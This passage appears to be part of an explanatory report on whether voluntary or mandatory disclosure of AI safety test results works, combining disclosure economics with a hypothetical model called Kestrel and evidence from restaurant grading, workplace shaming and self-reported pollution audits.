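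A government also makes a political choice when it leaves the decision to developers. Trump did so in June by keeping the tests voluntary, and California's legislature did so in 2025 by letting each company set its own danger thresholds. They or their successors could reverse these choices.

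## When disclosure works without inspection

Even if a government leaves safety decisions to developers, customers might still pressure them to make safer models. Suppose several companies sell models like Kestrel and buyers will pay more for a safer one. The safest developer has a good reason to publish its test results, and its rivals must then publish worse results or let buyers wonder what they are hiding. In 1981, two economists showed that under certain conditions almost every company in this position will publish, with no inspector and no law except one against lying.

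### Why silence can give a company away

Suppose four developers' models have safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30. Buyers know these four scores but not which model has which. If nobody publishes, buyers treat every model as a 60, the average. The developers with 90 and 70 can do better by publishing. Buyers then know that the two silent developers have the 50 and the 30, so they treat each of their models as a 40, and the developer with the 50 publishes too. Buyers can then work out that the last developer's score is 30.

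Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that it doesn't require competition. In one example, a seller has a closed box of apples and can keep quiet about the contents but can't lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven.

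*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but can't misreport it. Buyers assume the worst about anything he withholds, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so he does best by revealing everything. Readers who took this attitude to Kestrel's system card would assume the worst about a redacted paragraph, so the developer would disclose all it safely could to stop them imagining something worse than the truth.

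Grossman concluded that a law requiring disclosure is unnecessary where disclosure costs nothing. Such a law might do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits over omissions may overwhelm buyers with irrelevant detail. But Grossman asked readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution", since it fails when disclosure is costly.

It can fail in other ways too. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight conditions for unravelling. Milgrom's version also needs buyers to be able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", which comes first in this table:

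| Condition | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| Buyers can verify disclosures and notice omissions | Companies publish their best results and call the list complete |
| Quality has one clear dimension | Companies publish only what they do well |
| Companies know their own quality | Those with bad results pretend they never tested |
| Disclosure is free | Only the better companies find it worthwhile |
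| Sellers don't react to each other's disclosures | Two rivals both stay silent to avoid a price war |
| Buyers will pay for any improvement | Good news doesn't raise the price |
| Buyers all want the same thing | Better information makes buyers more sensitive to price, so even good companies avoid giving it |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Bad companies pass for average ones |
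| Buyers know how much quality varies | Companies keep quiet to avoid alarming buyers about the whole industry |

Cigarette makers illustrate the last problem. A company with a slightly less harmful cigarette had little to gain by publishing the evidence, because smokers would also have learned from it how harmful cigarettes were.

### When some companies have no evidence

Developers don't always know how safe their models are. Some haven't tested for a particular danger, and others have run tests too weak to prove anything. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines why managers withhold information that wouldn't help competitors. One reason is that outsiders can't tell a manager with bad news from one who has no news. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out the general theory.

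Suppose a model's safety, x, is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. Each developer has evidence of its model's safety with probability q. If it has evidence, it can publish the truth or stay silent. If it has none, it has to stay silent and can't prove that it has none. Buyers pay a price equal to the average safety they expect.

Let t be the price buyers will pay for a model whose developer stays silent. A developer with evidence publishes it if its x is above t, because buyers who see the evidence will pay x, and stays silent if its x is below t.

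To find t, buyers have to work out the average safety of the silent developers' models. A share 1 − q of all developers has no evidence, and their models average 0.5. A further share, q × t, has evidence of a score below t, and their models average t/2. Combining these in proportion to their numbers gives

t = [(1 − q) × 0.5 + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

The denominator is the share of all developers that stay silent. Multiplying both sides by it and collecting the terms gives

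qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

This is an ordinary quadratic equation, and its only positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

The share of developers that stay silent is the denominator, (1 − q) + qt, which equals √(1 − q) at this value of t.

| Developers with evidence (q) | Cutoff (t) | Share silent | Share hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 21% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 25% |
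| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 22% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

When half of developers have evidence, the 50% with nothing to publish and another 21% with a bad result to hide all stay silent, which is 71% of developers. Their models all sell as if their safety were 0.41. This overvalues a model with a safety of 0.05 and undervalues the models of developers that have no evidence, which average 0.5.

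More testing makes silence more suspicious, but it also produces more bad results to hide. As the share of developers with evidence rises from 50% to 90%, the share of all developers who hide it barely changes. Even when 99% have evidence, a tenth of developers stay silent, and about nine in ten of those are hiding evidence.

An independent inspector could help here just by confirming that Kestrel's developer had run a test, without revealing the result. Buyers would then know that the developer had evidence, and if it stayed silent they could assume the result was the worst possible, so it would have to publish. The inspector wouldn't need to judge whether Kestrel was safe. A developer can achieve some of this by itself if it announces a test in advance and sets a date for the results.

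Economists have reached different conclusions about whether disclosure becomes more common when quality is more uncertain, as it is for AI. In Smith's account of Dye's theory, if quality follows a bell curve, a wider spread makes no difference. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, find that greater uncertainty increases disclosure when companies have private costs of disclosing. They also find that full disclosure is still possible despite these costs if outcomes have heavy tails, meaning that extreme ones are relatively likely. One plausible reason is that buyers who can imagine a disastrous product will pay very little when a company discloses nothing. But *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) reports that greater uncertainty reduces disclosure when some companies lack information and buyers interpret disclosures imperfectly. This model seems to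 describe readers of a system card's biology section better.

### A duty to disclose can discourage testing

The calculation above treats q as fixed, but developers decide whether to test. Suppose testing is free and everyone knows it. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent developer got a bad result, because it could easily have tested. The developer therefore tests and publishes.

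If a law requires developers to publish every test result they have, buyers who trust the law conclude that a silent developer hasn't tested, and treat its model as average. A developer that fears a bad result can then get the price of an average model by not testing. The paradox, as Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) write in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, is that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose".

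The same numbers show how large the effect can be. If disclosure is compulsory, a developer that tests will get 0.5 on average, because good and bad results balance out. It will also get 0.5 if it doesn't test, so it gains nothing from testing. If disclosure is voluntary, a developer that doesn't test gets only t. One that tests gets x when the result is above t and can stay silent and take t when it isn't. Its average gain from testing is

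(1 − t)² / 2

A developer would spend up to 17% of the price of a perfectly safe model on testing when half of the other developers have evidence, and up to 29% when 90% do.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) presents a less extreme version. A company that has to disclose still gains from testing, because it can set a better price once it and its customers know the risk. But it always gains more from testing when it can hide bad news, so voluntary disclosure leads to more testing. Either system can be better for society, because voluntary disclosure reveals more good news, while compulsory disclosure reveals all the bad news that companies have found. For catastrophic risks, bad news is much more valuable than good, which is a strong reason to make disclosure compulsory if developers will still test for those risks.

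SB 53 only partly addresses this problem. A developer that never assessed the risk from internal use would have nothing to summarise for California. The law requires developers to carry out the assessments they commit to in their safety frameworks, but they can commit to tests that are unlikely to find much.

Polinsky and Shavell point out that compulsory disclosure would clearly be better than voluntary disclosure if a government could regulate testing perfectly, but real testing rules leave gaps. US bicycle makers have to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. A law that named a particular hacking test would become outdated much faster than one about brakes. Someone would also have to check that the developer had tried hard to elicit the model's hacking skills.

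Even a duty to disclose depends on whether officials can find out what a company knows. Polinsky and Shavell note that the state has legal powers to do this that a private auditor lacks.

**Liability.** Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it was careless. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, companies take just enough care to avoid paying, so the rule doesn't change their reasons to test or disclose. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers then don't need to know the risk, because they will be fully compensated and the price already includes the expected cost. Making disclosure compulsory makes no difference, and the company still has a reason to test, to learn what it is likely to owe.

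That result requires a company that can pay for the damage it causes. If Kestrel caused $10 billion of damage and its developer had $2 billion, the developer would have no financial reason to worry about the other $8 billion. Compulsory insurance could cover more of the loss, but an insurer would probably want to inspect the developer before setting a price.

Punishing concealment can also backfire. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) finds that a seller discloses less often when damages rise or getting caught becomes more likely. One explanation is that buyers will pay a silent seller more if they expect compensation later. This may matter less for AI disasters, because most victims won't have bought anything from the developer.

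A broad ban on half-truths looks more promising. Dye (2022) reports that it leads managers to disclose a wider range of what they know than a narrow ban does, and that managers disclose more over time if they have a duty to update old statements. If courts read SB 53's ban on misleading statements broadly, a company would face more legal risk for publishing an accurate but misleading account of catastrophic risks.

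### Restaurants, workplaces and factories

Restaurant hygiene grading is the best-known success of disclosure. Los Angeles County's inspectors had long scored restaurants on hygiene, but few diners saw the scores. In January 1998, the county began converting the scores into A, B and C grades, printed on cards for restaurant windows. Individual cities decided whether and when to require restaurants to display the cards, which let researchers compare places with different rules.

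*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* found that restaurants' inspection scores rose and that customers began to respond to hygiene. Revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants graded A and fell by about 1% at those graded C. It also estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

The finding on illness has not held up. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and found the same apparent benefit in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. A huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, so hospital admissions would have fallen afterwards anyway. The evidence that diners and restaurants responded to the grades is stronger, though scores can also rise because inspectors become more generous, not only because kitchens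 get cleaner.

Maricopa County, Arizona, offers a closer test of unravelling. From 2011, its restaurants could choose whether to have a grade. Inspectors had already done the work and posting a grade online was easy, so theory predicts that nearly every restaurant would post one. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Among restaurants with an A, the best were less likely to disclose than the weaker ones, perhaps because they were confident they didn't need a grade. Customers who took a missing grade as a bad sign would therefore have avoided some of the county's cleanest kitchens.

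Workplace safety provides stronger evidence that publicity can change behaviour. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson compared cases just above and just below the cutoff. The violations were similar, so any later difference probably came from the publicity. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that the agency would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

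The restaurant grades in Los Angeles and the press releases in Johnson's study both published what government inspectors had found. They made inspections much more effective, but without inspections there would have been nothing to publish. A company that writes its own system card is assessing itself, more like a restaurant that chooses its own grade.

A 1986 US law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals each year, and the government publishes their figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories may estimate their releases and don't have to install new monitors. Reported releases fell sharply after publication began, and many people took this as proof that disclosure worked.

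Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton checked the reports in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006). They compared changes in reported air emissions with readings from government monitors and found that large reported drops didn't always appear in the air. They also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many kinds of naturally varying data, the chance that a number begins with the digit d is roughly

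log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, didn't fit this pattern. This is a good reason to doubt the figures, though it doesn't prove that factories lied, since rough estimates can also produce unusual patterns of digits. De Marchi and Hamilton could find the problem only because the government had its own monitors.

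Hiring an auditor doesn't necessarily make disclosures accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to have their pollution audited but chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, while independent checks found that 59% did.

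For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other teams repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate measurements. False reports that a factory met the standard fell by 80%. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The researchers introduced most of the changes to the audits together, so it is hard to know how much each contributed. The reports went to a regulator that could shut a factory down, so the factories had a strong reason to care about them.

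More frequent inspections alone achieved less. In a related experiment, the same team and the regulator more than doubled inspections at randomly chosen factories. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that inspectors found more violations but compliance improved only slightly. The regulator was already focusing on the factories it suspected were worst, so many of the extra visits went to factories it was unlikely to punish.

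Dranove and Jin describe similar conflicts of interest among other certifiers. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and garages that test car exhausts can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Competition can make this worse, since a seller can look for the most lenient certifier. Reputation doesn't always help, because a garage known for leniency may get more business. Many local authorities in the US therefore send anonymous testers to check the garages. AI developers still choose most of their evaluators, even where they have given up the right to veto a report.

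### How well the comparison fits AI

Restaurants serve thousands of meals, so a dirty kitchen will probably make somebody ill before long. AI catastrophes are much rarer. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1% chance. The first has a 90% chance of causing none in ten years, and the second has a 99% chance. Customers would probably see two clean records, though the first developer was ten times as dangerous. Even hospitals often have too few deaths for their death rates to show reliably which are better. Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so customers could learn more from them, but many happen inside the developer, where outsiders can't count them.

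A diner who chooses a dirty restaurant also risks getting ill. If Kestrel helps someone attack a water plant, most of the victims will never have bought it. To see how much this matters, suppose that every developer has evidence and that publishing it costs c, perhaps because it reveals trade secrets. Buyers bear only a fraction w of the harm, so they will pay only w for each unit of safety. If developers with safety below T stay silent, their models average T/2. A developer right at the cutoff can raise its price by w × T/2 if it publishes, and it will do so only if that covers the cost:

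T = 2c / w

If publishing costs 0.03 and buyers bear all the harm, only developers below 0.06 stay silent. If buyers bear a tenth of the harm, every developer below 0.6 stays silent. If they bear a twentieth, nobody publishes.

The problem is worse for dual-use capabilities, because some buyers want the ability that makes the model dangerous. A company that tests its own software might prefer a Kestrel that can produce 60 working attacks to one that can produce 8. Publishing the higher number could then increase sales of the more dangerous model.

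When measurement is weak, developers can also look good by publishing only their best results. Milgrom finds that a salesman whose buyers can absorb only a few pieces of data reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a middling developer runs 20 safety tests, with scores spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, and publishes the best three. Those three will average about 0.90. Milgrom's buyers know how many results exist and assume the missing ones are no better than the worst one published. A reader who thinks the developer ran only three tests will greatly overestimate how well it did.

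Developers also influence how much a test can reveal. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, conclude that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test. Shishkin (2023), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, finds that sellers prefer pass/fail tests when testing often fails to produce evidence. A system card that reports only that a model is below a danger threshold fits this pattern, because readers can't tell a narrow pass from a comfortable one. DeMarzo and colleagues find that a public authority could improve the information by raising the standard, which for AI would mean that someone other than the developer chooses the threshold.

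Few customers can respond to bad news about catastrophic risk. Most can't interpret a test of a model's virology skills, and many don't know which dangers to ask about. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, find that a monopolist is less likely to disclose when more of its customers are unaware of a possible harm. According to *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, the incentive to disclose also weakens if even a small fraction of customers assume that every product is very safe. A customer who understands the danger may find only two or three other models that are good enough for the job, and their developers may be no safer.

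Disclosure should work better for ordinary failures. If Kestrel sometimes deletes customers' files, the customers suffer the loss, and they can count the failures and switch to a rival. The developer could also offer to pay for every deleted file. Grossman showed that when a seller can't easily prove quality, a full warranty can largely take the place of proof, because buyers will suspect a seller who refuses to offer one. But a developer can't credibly offer a warranty against a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

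These market pressures all work only when the product is sold. Nobody outside the company buys the version of Kestrel without safeguards that the engineers use, so the company's silence about it doesn't lower its price.
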